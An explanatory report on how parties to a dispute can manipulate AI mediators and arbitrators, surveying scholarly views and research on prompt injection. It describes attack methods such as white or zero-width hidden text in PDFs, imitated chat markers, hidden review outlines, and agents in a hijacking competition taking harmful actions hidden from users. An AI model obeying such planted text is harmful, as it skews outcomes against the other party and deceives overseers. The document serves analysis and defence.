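# How parties to a dispute can manipulate an AI mediator, and how far its impartiality can hold

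## How AI mediators read what the parties submit

An AI mediator is a language model that helps the parties to a dispute reach a settlement. It summarizes their positions, asks them questions and proposes terms, but it has no power to bind them. Its only information about the dispute comes from what the parties submit: statements, contracts, photographs and answers to its questions. A party who wants more than the case deserves can manipulate these submissions by hiding instructions in a document, having its own AI rewrite a statement until models respond well to it, inventing evidence, or leaving out relevant facts. How well these tactics work, and how impartial the model can remain despite them, depend a good deal on how it processes the submissions.

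### Mediation, arbitration and adjudication

In mediation, a neutral person talks to both sides, often separately, but the parties decide the outcome, and if they cannot agree there is no result. In arbitration, the parties agree, usually in a contract signed before the dispute, that a private arbitrator will decide, and courts enforce the award. In adjudication, a judge decides under the authority of the state and does not need the consent of the person sued.

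Language models now work in all three. Dyspute.ai, a company founded by the lawyer Renee Jackson, runs an AI mediator called Adri for small disputes such as withheld deposits and missing refunds. As Jackson explained in MedAItion's *Meet Adri*, the model first chats privately with each party about what happened, which documents matter and what a resolution would look like. It then makes a non-binding proposal before the parties start trading offers. Each party votes on the proposal and can see the other's vote, but not the other's private comments, and bargaining continues with revised proposals and counteroffers. The beta version had no human mediator, but testers asked for one, so since January 2026 a human mediator can read the whole file and step in.

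Some evidence suggests that models do this work competently when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), a study of language models as intermediaries in online disputes, the models scored well on impartiality. A contributor to Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* led a model through a chain of prompts on twelve anonymized disputes, and its settlement figure was within 10% of the actual one every time. That result came only after careful adjustment of the prompts, so it probably overstates the model's ability.

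An AI arbitrator or AI judge is a model that decides a dispute or drafts the decision for a human to sign. In courts, it is mostly individual judges who have used AI, and some have drawn criticism for AI-related errors in their rulings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. Arbitration has gone further, with a procedure built around a model.

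### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a not-for-profit body that has administered private dispute resolution since 1926. In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it announced a system that the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described as the first AI arbitrator at a major arbitral institution. The AAA trained the system on past construction awards. Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, partners at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, put the number at about 1,400 in Law360 (2025). The account of a case below follows the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), with details from its *AI Arbitrator* page.

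1. Both parties opt in. The claimant files a short account of the dispute, names the sum wanted and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree. If the respondent declines, a case that the parties had already agreed to arbitrate with the AAA goes to its ordinary procedure.
2. The parties upload their arguments, exhibits and legal authority. The claimant goes first, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply, each within ten business days of the last step. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions.
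3. The AI summarizes each party's claims, exhibits and law, and the party confirms or corrects the summary. The AI then writes up the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, and the parties can comment on that for the human arbitrator's benefit.
4. The AI analyzes the key issues, the human arbitrator comments on the analysis, and the AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft.
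5. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it. After that a party can ask only for the correction of clerical and arithmetical slips.

The system began with construction disputes and now also takes commercial ones, provided there are two parties and the case needs no hearing. It had not produced an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The American Arbitration Association (AAA) reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, as results of early testing.

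How much the AI decides depends partly on what counts as a decision. The AAA tells the public that the tool makes no case decisions on its own, but under its rules the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human arbitrator then reviews. Fulya Gorer worries in *AI Arbitration* (2026) that arbitrators will become reviewers of machine output, because people who check a machine's recommendation tend to accept it. A manipulative party would therefore naturally target the preliminary decision, since a favorable one gives that party the outcome it wants if the arbitrator leaves it unchanged.

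### One stream of text

A human arbitrator who opens the claimant's brief knows that the claimant wrote it. If the brief ordered the arbitrator to rule for the claimant, the arbitrator would find the order absurd and hold it against whoever wrote it. A language model can't be as sure who wrote the text it reads, because of the way it receives its input.

The operator, the company or institution that runs the mediator, writes instructions telling the model to stay neutral, work only from the case file, propose a figure and give reasons. The operator's software then extracts the text from the parties' documents and joins it to those instructions, usually with labels and markers to show where each piece begins. The model receives all of this as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It produces its answer one token at a time, calculating what is likely to come next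 given everything in the sequence so far. Developers train models to rank an operator's instructions above text that appears in a document. This ranking is a learned tendency that can be strong or weak, and the two kinds of text are not strictly separated the way a program and its data are in well-built conventional software.

A party can therefore place text in an exhibit that the model treats as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. The text need not be visible to people, since software that extracts words from a file may also pick up white type on a white page. A party can also influence the model more subtly, because the model processes the order, length, tone and repetition of the facts along with the facts themselves. Any of these can shift the answer a little, even when every sentence is true and nothing looks like a command.

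In the AAA's procedure, and probably in any mediation with a long file, the model writes summaries and later reasons from them. A slanted phrase that survives into a summary is no longer attributed to the party who wrote it, so both the model at the next stage and the human who reviews the draft will read it as part of the neutral's own account of the case. This is one reason to let the parties check the summaries, though that defense needs its own examination.

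Telling an AI mediator to use only the case file keeps it from bringing in invented facts from outside, but doesn't protect against invented facts that a party has put in the file. Jackson told MedAItion that Adri, for example, must treat the case file as its whole world.

### What a party controls, knows and wants

In an invented dispute, a roofer has replaced a homeowner's roof and sent a final bill for $9,400. The homeowner refuses to pay because water came in beside the chimney after the first heavy rain. The roofer blames old brickwork that the contract did not cover, while the homeowner blames the metal flashing, which the roofer installed. Each has a copy of the contract, some photographs and a string of text messages. Filing with the AAA's AI arbitrator would cost more than a quarter of the bill, so they try an AI mediator.

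The roofer controls only one side of the record. They write a statement, choose which photographs and messages to submit and in what order and format, answer the mediator's questions, comment on its summaries and vote on its proposals. They do not control the homeowner's submission, the operator's instructions or the choice of model.

The procedure determines how much of the roofer's account the homeowner can answer. In a private intake chat, the homeowner never reads what the roofer wrote, so a false detail can go unchallenged unless it prompts a question from the model or a human mediator notices it. The American Arbitration Association's exchange of written submissions is more open, but the claimant's reply may contain new evidence supporting the claim. Under the association's schedule, the respondent cannot file another submission to answer that evidence and can only comment on the AI's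 summaries.

A party can learn the published rules and the order of the steps, and sometimes more. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) sells a companion product, the Resolution Simulator, which gives a party acting alone a simulated decision on its dispute. In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026), the association insisted that the two tools serve different purposes. But the law firm Dechert had told clients in April that the simulator would use the same AI reasoning, and suggested trying a simulator to test what the system can do. A party that does so gets a preview, before filing, of how the arbitrator may react. The exact wording of the operator's instructions, the AI's analysis of the issues and the draft award remain hidden.

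Parties learn more from a mediator during a case than from an arbitrator. The parties to an AAA case see summaries before the award, while the roofer in mediation can comment on a proposal and see how the next one changes. Over several rounds, this lets the roofer test what sways the model handling the case. The revised figures may also hint at what the homeowner has said in private.

Parties also have a different aim in arbitration, where they want to win, or to win more. In mediation, the roofer needs a proposal favorable enough to be worth the trouble, but not so favorable that the homeowner votes no.

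### Where advocacy shades into manipulation

Parties are expected to favor their own side. The roofer may lead with the best photograph, press a favorable reading of the contract and hire a good writer. The roofer may also organize the submission so that an AI can read it easily, since clear headings and numbered exhibits help human readers too and the homeowner can do the same. But it is clearly wrong for the roofer to forge an inspection report or use invisible text to instruct the model to rule in the roofer's favor.

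Plenty of conduct falls between these. Suppose the roofer's own AI rewrites a truthful statement two hundred times and keeps whichever version a model scores highest. This could be compared to a lawyer rehearsing before a mock jury, but the winning version may score well because of quirks in the model that are unrelated to the dispute. Or suppose the roofer leaves out a text message that half admits the flashing was too short. Many negotiators would call that hard bargaining, but a mediator who relies on the file would feel deceived. A true and moving account of the roofer's money troubles is also hard to classify, because it bears on what the roofer needs but hardly at all on why the chimney leaks.

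One test of a tactic is whether it would still work if the other party and the human neutral knew about it. Invisible text fails this test, while good headings pass. The two hundred drafts are harder to judge, since their effect on the model might survive disclosure. A second test is whether the change gives the reader a reason that bears on the dispute. The optimized wording is suspect by that standard, but so is much of what people pay lawyers for. The AAA's requirement that parties behave honestly rules out the forged report but doesn't settle the other cases.

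### Measuring the manipulation effect

The size of an effect can be measured without settling that argument. The manipulation effect is the change in outcome caused by altering a submission while the merits stay fixed. The merits are the facts and the law, or whatever standards the parties have agreed on, that ought to determine the result. They depend on the roof and the contract, not on what is in the file, so a forged report doesn't change them.

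For a decision, the effect is a change in the probability of winning:

*effect = P(win with the altered submission) − P(win with the plain submission)*

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so an experimenter runs the same case many times. If an AI judge finds for the roofer in 50 of 100 runs on the plain submission and in 62 of 100 on the altered one, the effect is 12 percentage points.

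For a mediation, the effect is a change in the proposed settlement:

*effect = average proposal with the altered submission − average proposal with the plain submission*

In a dispute over a $9,400 roofing bill, for example, the mediator might propose that the homeowner pay $4,700, half the bill, if the roofer's submission is plain, but $6,100 if it is manipulated. The manipulation raises the proposed payment by $1,400, or about 15% of the sum in dispute.

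The $4,700 is a baseline, not necessarily the right answer. If the plain submission presented a good case badly, the altered one may have brought the proposal closer to what the merits support. The homeowner can also reject the $6,100 proposal, though bargaining will then probably start from that figure instead of $4,700. Outside an experiment, nobody sees both figures, so a homeowner who receives the $6,100 proposal with a page of reasonable-sounding explanation has no way of knowing that another figure was likely.

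Most of the available evidence concerns AI judges, graders and jurors, which pick a winner or give a score. A mediator does neither, but a party can influence how it summarizes the dispute (changing "the leak" to "the alleged leak", for example), which questions it asks and what terms it proposes. The same kinds of model read the same kinds of text in both roles, so a weakness found in an AI judge is a fair reason to suspect the same weakness in an AI mediator, though the size of the effect may differ. An influence too weak to change any verdict could still change a proposed dollar amount. On the other hand, a settlement, unlike a verdict, needs the other party's consent.

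Research on simulated mediation has done little to close this gap. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models in every role to simulate more than 14,000 mediations based on 330 real Chinese civil disputes. Legal experts compared simulated with human mediation on 20 disputes, and preferred the simulated mediator's preliminary solution in half the comparisons and the human's in a tenth. On awareness of fairness, they preferred the human in 25% of comparisons and the simulated mediator in 10%, with the rest ties. The experiment varied how competitive or cooperative the parties were, but none of them set out to corrupt the mediator. Doing so with a false account of events would also have been hard, because the researchers gave the mediator facts from the case record in place of its own investigation, whereas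 Adri has only what the two parties choose to tell it.

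## Four views on whether an AI mediator can withstand a manipulative party

People who write about AI in dispute resolution generally accept that a party may try to manipulate the model, but they disagree about what, if anything, would protect it. Some treat manipulation as a security flaw that engineers can reduce to a tolerable level. Others would give both sides capable advocates, so that their distortions offset each other. Many lawyers see it as a new form of familiar misconduct, and rely on duties of candor, sanctions and a human who is accountable for the result. Some scholars and judges think a model should not settle contested matters at all. Several writers hold more than one of these views. Nearly all of this writing is about judges or arbitrators, so applying its arguments to a mediator is an inference.

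### Manipulation as a security fault

The boldest version of the engineering view comes from Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025). *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* presents Arbitrus, an AI service for private arbitration that charges a flat $10,000. Gandall and McLaren are executives of the company behind it. The three argue that a human arbitrator knows a company that keeps losing will hire someone else, and could shade an award in its favor without anyone finding out. They say an AI has no such incentive. It "physically cannot be partial", they write, and anyone who programs it to favor one side leaves a trail in the code. They accept that a party may try to hack it, so a component named Ra.ai rewrites each query to guard against hostile prompts, and a human reviewer provides a second safeguard.

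This argument covers only some kinds of partiality. Unlike a corrupt programmer, a roofer who tunes the wording of a statement doesn't change any code, so Ra.ai and the reviewer have to provide most of the protection against a party to the dispute.

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2019) argues more carefully that designers can shut out some influences, for example by giving an AI judge no channel for private approaches from a party. Testers can look for other influences by submitting the same case twice with one irrelevant detail altered, and correct the program if the answer changes without good reason. Nobody can reliably do this with a human judge. The manipulation effect is the same kind of comparison, applied to changes that a party makes on purpose.

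Volokh asks only that an AI judge be at least as fair as human judges. That standard is hard to apply to manipulation. Oisin Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, concedes that nobody knows whether models are easier or harder to persuade than human judges in similar situations, because finding out would require experiments on the judges. Engineers can report that a defense halves the effect of a manipulation, but they can't yet say whether the remaining effect is worse than what parties already face with human judges.

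Other writers want courts to do more of the testing themselves. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, propose a secure environment, run by the judiciary, where judges could compare models and study their failures before using them in live cases. They oppose a ban because litigants would go on using AI while courts learned nothing about how it fails. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, fault the chat window for showing one answer and hiding how much the answer varies from run to run. An interface that showed many answers side by side would help a judge notice when a conclusion depends on wording.

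Hidden text looks like the easiest form of manipulation for engineers to prevent. In the blog post *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, Judge Schlegel warns that if a party can pass guidance to the court's AI tool through a PDF layer the judge never sees, "the adversarial system is in trouble". But he allows that vendors may already strip out hidden layers, which would lessen the worry.

Some supporters of testing and better design acknowledge substantial risks. Ho and Martin accept that models' answers about the ordinary meaning of words seem easy to manipulate. Nielsen and colleagues warn against uncritical use in hard cases, where an unsure judge may rely on a model when it is more likely to fail. Volokh thinks manipulation may be a more serious danger with AI judges than with human ones. A single program might decide a large share of all cases, so a trick that works on it could work in many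 of them. Its errors are also unfamiliar. A likable lawyer may sway a human judge a little, but "magic words" could conceivably win a ruling from a model, which we do not expect with a human judge.

Volokh expects military and security agencies, which face the same problem, to pay for solutions that courts can borrow. That prediction would be much less plausible if attackers who know about a defense routinely get around it. It would also be less plausible if the only effective filters removed facts the mediator needs.

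### Capable advocates on both sides

A decision-maker has to be open to argument. Suttle cites the old principle of hearing both sides, and adds that hearing them is not enough if nothing they say could change the outcome. A model that ignored argument would be hard to manipulate but a bad judge. Suttle uses "persuadability" for a different problem, in which a model's decision depends on who argues rather than on the case itself. This gives an advantage to the side that can afford the better advocate, human or AI.

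One remedy is to make good advocates cheap. Volokh remarks that for many people even a mediocre AI lawyer may be better than none. In *Automating oral argument*, the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky concludes that an AI lawyer would be an above-average advocate in the US Supreme Court, and he wants courts to permit AI lawyers at oral argument. Neither claims that two such advocates would cancel each other's distortions, but adversarial procedure rests on that premise, as do some economic theory about competing advocates and AI safety research on debate. In that research, two models argue opposite sides before a less capable judge, and researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

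Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, work out a legal version in detail for contracts that leave out a term the parties now need. One side asks a model what the rest of the contract implies and offers the answer as evidence, along with the model's version, the prompt and the settings. The other side runs its own query, perhaps with a different prompt or model. The judge can then ask whether either prompt was loaded, require both sides to show how much the answer changes with the question, or appoint a neutral expert to run a third query. Arbel and Hoffman call contestation "part of the recipe" and expect disclosure to enforce itself because both sides have the same contract.

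That last condition often fails in mediation. After private intake chats, an AI advocate for the homeowner can argue the homeowner's story more forcefully, but it can't check or rebut what the roofer said because it hasn't seen it.

Offsetting also requires the two pushes to be about equal. Suppose the roofer's AI would raise the mediator's proposal from $4,700 to $6,100, and the homeowner's AI would lower it by $600. If the effects add up, the mediator proposes $5,500, and the roofer keeps $800 of the advantage. Even if the pushes were equal on average, individual proposals could be far off, with one homeowner overpaying by $1,000 and the next underpaying by as much.

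Arbel and Hoffman admit that their method could become as costly and indeterminate as a battle of expert witnesses, though they think this would be uncommon because the method would be stable enough in ordinary cases. They also warn that different models tend to make the same mistakes. If the roofer's AI, the homeowner's AI and the mediator share a blind spot, arguing among them will not reveal it. Arbel and Hoffman do not recommend that judges or arbitrators have models draft their decisions, so they support the balance view only in part. Re, in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts a sort of arms race between courts and the public as persuasive writing becomes easy to produce.

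The case for balance depends on the side with the better case usually making the better argument. It would be much weaker if the stronger model kept winning whichever side it was given, or if a party gained more from a false account than it lost to the other side's rebuttal.

### An old wrong in a new form

Many lawyers see hiding instructions in a filing as an attempt to mislead the tribunal, which was wrong before anyone used AI. In *Prompt Injection*, Ben Ammar and Shearman (2026), two lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, apply the existing rules for solicitors in England and Wales. Solicitors must act with integrity and put forward only statements that are properly arguable, and both duties still apply when they use an AI tool. A Brazilian labor court has already fined lawyers over a hidden instruction.

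Ben Ammar and Shearman would also have parties to an arbitration agree at the first case management conference on how to protect the integrity of documents, when to disclose the use of AI, and what happens if someone is caught. They recommend that legal teams screen documents from the other side for hidden text before an AI tool reads them, keep records of AI-assisted work and, where necessary, preserve the right to demand a fresh human review.

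Other writers add to the scheme. Arbel and Hoffman want severe, visible sanctions, and say that a litigant who secretly steers a model is like one who bribes an expert. A commentary in Mealey's International Arbitration Report (2025) calls on arbitral institutions to disclose how far an AI was involved and what data it used, under rules that the parties cannot waive. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats the prompt behind a legal analysis as evidence that the other side may demand to see, and calls appeal to a human judge an important safeguard.

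The responsible human matters most, because rules about candor work only when someone notices the misconduct. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines an arrangement in which a model helps write the judgment while the judge keeps "ultimate epistemic control" and answers for the result. Some legislators want to require a human decision. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI and sent it to the state Assembly, Bloomberg Government reported.

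How much control the human keeps in practice is unclear. Suttle quotes the chief technology officer of the American Arbitration Association as saying that the whole idea of an AI arbitrator is "to let the AI lead", with a human to review and validate the output.

Unlike filters, professional rules cover conduct that leaves no technical trace, such as forging an inspection report. They are weaker in small mediations. The roofer and the homeowner probably have no lawyers, so nobody risks losing a law license. With no award to challenge and no appeal, a homeowner who later discovered the forgery would have to go to court to undo the settlement, and the sum at stake may not justify the cost.

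Ben Ammar and Shearman acknowledge that relying solely on a human decision-maker would avoid the risk of prompt injection, but they think it better to keep using AI within a framework designed to protect document integrity. They also point out that a lawyer can't see whether a client or witness has already run a document through another AI system that absorbed hidden text, and that people without lawyers may not know manipulation is possible. If most manipulation went undetected, or if reviewers approved manipulated drafts about as readily as clean ones, sanctions and signatures would do little to contain it. Tuned wording is especially hard to contain this way, since it may not break any rule.

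### Keeping models out of contested decisions

A party may be able to practice on a copy of the model that will judge the dispute. A lawyer who has appeared before a human judge for twenty years may know the judge's habits well, but can't do this. Volokh describes a litigant who tests thousands of versions on the judging program itself and files the best one, much like the roofer with his two hundred drafts, but on a larger scale. A mock jury is expensive and only resembles the real one.

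Some commercial products already offer a limited form of rehearsal. One is the American Arbitration Association's simulator. Advocate's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* reports that a tool in the legal research service Westlaw is advertised as showing lawyers the same analysis of the briefs that judges can see. If the company that makes a model became a party to a dispute, it would be better placed than any customer. Ho and Martin warn that an AI firm must not be able to adjust its litigation strategy to a judge's history of prompts. According to an article in Lawfare, outsiders cannot independently verify AI labs' claims about the values built into their models.

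Volokh nevertheless concludes that these dangers should not rule out AI judges. The scholars and judges who argue for restraint mostly give other reasons, so the case against using a decision-maker that anyone can practice on beforehand has to combine the dangers he describes with their arguments for restraint.

The most fundamental objection is philosophical. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's rulings would rely on correlations among things like patterns of syntax, while a valid judicial decision needs a different kind of rationale. If that is right, rehearsal might work because a party could change the pattern without offering any new reason.

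*Judge AI* (2026) tentatively concludes that models can serve as judges only in cases where rules apply mechanically and society accepts applying them that way. It raises the possibility of AI resolving certain low-stakes disputes, subject to review by human judges.

The federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom favors some use of AI and has consulted models about the ordinary meaning of words. Nielsen and colleagues note that he listed attempts by lawyers and litigants to manipulate the models among the drawbacks. But in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* he rejects asking a chatbot to answer the very question a case presents. A judge quoted in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a Polish study, welcomes help with mechanical work but says of AI that "what it must never do is decide for us".

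Most of these people would still let models assist. In Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, the law professor Frank Pasquale and the former federal judge Katherine Forrest see value in models that digest long records or act as a sounding board. This concedes more than it seems to, because a party can rehearse against an assistant too, and Volokh expects a supervising judge to spot only some of the resulting problems.

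The case for restraint is somewhat weaker in mediation because the homeowner can always refuse. A cautious institution might let a model ask questions and summarize but leave the dollar figure to a person, although a slanted summary could still influence that figure. The argument from rehearsal would be weakened much more if rehearsed submissions did no better than ordinary good ones with the model actually in use, or if lawyers gained as much from studying human judges. Neither result would answer Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection, which doesn't depend on how accurate or robust the model is.

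### Where the views part

Much of the rest of the disagreement turns on six questions that evidence can help answer.

1. Can models separate evidence from instructions? If a model nearly always treats text in an exhibit as something a party wrote, hidden commands become a minor nuisance. If it doesn't, the operator has to catch them before the model reads the file, or give the decision to a human.

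2. Does tuning pay? A party usually has to practice on a stand-in for the mediator. The fear of rehearsal is justified only if the gains carry over to the real mediator and exceed what a good writer could get honestly.

3. Does filtering preserve the merits? A program that rewrites the roofer's statement in neutral language may remove a slanted phrase. It may also remove the one detail that shows who caused the leak.

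4. Does openness help attackers more than parties? Volokh sees a trade-off: if anyone can run the judging program, an advocacy group can check it for bias and a litigant can search it for weaknesses. Arbel and Hoffman want prompts disclosed, and expect companies to run a contract through an agreed model before signing it, so that both know how the model will read its silences. Gandall and colleagues hope eventually to sell advance rulings, and suggest notifying the other party whenever one side obtains one. Timing may explain part of this disagreement. Before a dispute, neither side knows which answer it will need, but afterward each side knows exactly what to search for.

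5. Does opposing advocacy cancel? It might do so when both sides have similar tools and see the same file, and fail when one has a better model or when the mediator hears them separately.

6. Is misconduct caught? Sanctions deter little if nobody finds the hidden text or the forged report, and a human signature protects the parties only if the person signing would notice that something was wrong.

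## Whether hidden instructions in documents still steer models

The best recent models ignore most plain commands hidden in documents. Commands for something close to the model's real task, such as a kinder evaluation, still tend to work. Hidden text that only adds a false or flattering fact, without giving a command, is harder for models to resist. This is also what people mostly hide in résumés, the only kind of document in which hidden text has been counted on a large scale.

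### From the page to the model

Suppose the roofer sends the mediator a two-page statement as a PDF. The file is a list of instructions for drawing each character in a given font and color at a given point on the page. A PDF viewer carries out these instructions, and the homeowner reads the result.

Many AI services start from the plain text that an extraction program collects from the same file, rather than from that picture. In the extracted text, a sentence set in white type, in one-point type or beyond the edge of the page can look like any other. Text can also be hidden in the file's metadata or in the zero-width characters that Ben Ammar and Shearman describe, which take up no space on the screen.

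The conversion to plain text can also discard the coordinates, fonts and other details that would have shown that no person was meant to see the sentence (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026, *CrackedPDFs*). A filter that checks the text afterward can then use only the wording.

Suppose the roofer has added a line in white text stating that an inspector blamed the brickwork. The model can read the line, but the homeowner can't see it. The model may then describe the roofer's account as backed by an inspection, and the homeowner can't rebut the line unless the model mentions it.

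Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, searched systematically for places where the PDF standard or common software lets the extracted text differ from the page, and built test files for 25 such gaps. Some need no hidden text. A PDF can carry substitute wording for a passage, a feature meant for accessibility and copying, so the page can show one word while the extractor returns another. In other files, the software extracts the right words in the wrong order because it reads down two columns that a person would read across. In a table of repair costs, that could attach a price to the wrong item without anyone intending it.

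All seven commercial AI services that Liu and Ming tested were open to at least 12 of the 25 gaps, and the worst was open to 21. The planted text contained harmless claims rather than commands, so the result shows that altered text reaches the model but doesn't show whether the model would obey it. Exposure depended mainly on the software that prepares the document. The same model could receive different text through a company's web chat than through its programming interface, so an operator can't judge the risk from the model's name.

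A service can instead give the model an image of each page, which hides white text from the model as well as from people. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, checked two of their test files this way, and none of their models could detect the white text. But an image can also contain hidden words, such as faint lettering in the corner of a photograph of the chimney. Liu and Ming also found a web chat service that excluded the extracted text for short PDFs but included it for longer ones, and the file in a dispute is often long.

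### Why a model obeys a document

Once the roofer's line of white text is in the input, nothing marks it as hidden. The labels that separate the roofer's statement from the operator's instructions are only text, so a party can imitate them. Lin (2025) notes in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* that injected commands become more effective when placed inside a copy of the markers that chat software uses to separate speakers. Developers also train models to carry out requests worded in many different ways, and a model doesn't automatically stop doing so when a request appears in an exhibit.

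Developers teach a model to put the operator's instructions first by writing examples in which a document contains an order that conflicts with the operator's task, then rewarding the model for ignoring the order and doing the task. After many such examples, the model gives less weight to commands in the part of its input where documents usually appear. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) lists training among several kinds of defense and notes that determined attackers keep getting around these defenses.

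This training also has limits for a mediator. The model should ignore an order in the roofer's statement, but its job requires it to consider the roofer's account of the facts. Training can therefore block a command to favor the roofer and still do nothing about a false claim that an inspector blamed the brickwork.

### Tests on models that grade and judge

Guo and colleagues used questions that any model should get right, such as 1 + 2. Each PDF began with an instruction to skip the question and give a particular answer, in white type in some files and black in others. The samples are tiny, but according to their tables, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave the answer named in the white text in all 19 cases where that answer was wrong.

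DeepSeek-V3, also from 2024, never changed its answer because of white text, but it usually followed the same instruction in black. Most likely, the white text never reached the model because the extraction software left it out. Gemini 2.5 Flash got some questions wrong even without injected text, so its results are hard to interpret.

The other three models, which reason at length before answering, did better. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did not follow the white text in any of 21 cases. When the instructions were in black type, o3 followed none of the seven wrong ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed two and DeepSeek-R1 followed five. A dispute would probably be a harder test, because a hidden instruction can sway an uncertain judgment more easily than it can change the answer to simple arithmetic.

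*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested models as judges of work including chatbot answers, search results and code. An attack counted as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or flipped the choice between two answers. Each percentage below comes from 200 trials, 50 in each of four tasks.

| Judge model (year of release) | Plain command | Command after a string of rare words | Command after misleading context |
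|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% |

A fourth attack, which used a computer search to find effective wording, did even better against most of the models. The plain command succeeded about half as often against the two commercial models as against the three smaller open ones. These rates may overstate the effect on a dispute. A two-point change in score in either direction counted as a success, even if it hurt the attacker. Maloyan and Namiot also ran the commercial models at default settings, under which scores can vary from run to run, so some successes may be noise.

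*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis of October 2026 (Maloyan, 2026), repeats the same percentages without new measurements, but gives margins of error of six to seven points instead of three to five. The percentages describe models released between 2023 and 2025. The thesis also reports that attacks on the judge's own instructions worked considerably better than attacks through submitted text, the only route open to the roofer.

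Research on the security of model judges is fairly thin. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) looked at 863 works for their review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* and kept 45, under strict rules about journals and authors. Those 45 also cover the use of model judges as defenses and as tools for attackers.

### Hidden prompts in peer review

The nearest large precedent is in scientific peer review. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had put hidden instructions for AI reviewers in papers on the preprint server arXiv. The researchers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Search Engine Journal. Reviewers were supposed to read the papers themselves, but some were giving them to chatbots, and the hidden text was meant to influence the chatbots' reviews.

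Lin searched for more cases and found 18 papers in all. Ten contained hidden instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The remaining three contained a detailed outline for the review, with strengths to praise and minor, easily fixed weaknesses to mention. The outlines are the most worrying type for mediation because they produce a review that looks balanced. A hidden outline in the roofer's statement could have the mediator concede a few small points to the homeowner and say little about the flashing.

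Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers or in published papers, but considers 18 an undercount because authors could hide text in the version they send to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Several of the prompts were nearly identical, which suggests authors copied them from one another.

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defense because a real trap would work without requesting praise. The hidden text could instead tell the model to review a different paper. Organizers can also use hidden text to catch AI-written reviews. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) tested white text that makes such reviews carry a recognizable mark.

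Publishers had no common policy on AI in peer review. Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature allowed limited use with disclosure. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave every paper submitted to its 2026 conference an AI-written review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. A model therefore officially read the papers, as it reads the file in an AI mediation. Hidden instructions also spread to litigation, where courts in Brazil and Connecticut have punished their use.

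It is less clear whether the original prompts had any effect. *Publish to Perish*, a 2025 study of attacks on AI-assisted peer review, tested one of them. The model still listed weaknesses, although the prompt told it not to, and it rated the paper very highly even without the hidden text. In Lin's own test, hidden prompts had no effect when the user asked for critical comments. However, Lin also cites earlier research in which manipulation raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

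A much larger test supports that earlier research. Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin had ChatGPT and Gemini review 100 real papers, varied the hidden text and its position, and collected 42,000 outputs. Search Engine Journal reports that text meant to make the review more positive succeeded more than 98% of the time on both systems. That figure exaggerates the effect of the manipulation if the models would have praised many of the papers anyway. But hidden text telling the model to refuse the review also worked more than 98% of the time, and chatbots rarely refuse such a task unprompted. The study appeared in July 2026, so hidden commands are probably not just a problem for older models.

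### Newer models

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email or editing code, give a very different impression. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, most of them from 2025. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action, and in nearly all scenarios the agent also had to hide this from its user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

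A low success rate per attempt doesn't protect against someone who can keep trying. Successes accumulated steadily throughout the competition, and at a rate of 0.5% an attacker can expect one success in 200 attempts. The roofer normally files one statement and perhaps a few comments on the mediator's summaries, so a single hidden command is much less likely to succeed than repeated attempts. Unlike the roofer, the competitors also saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

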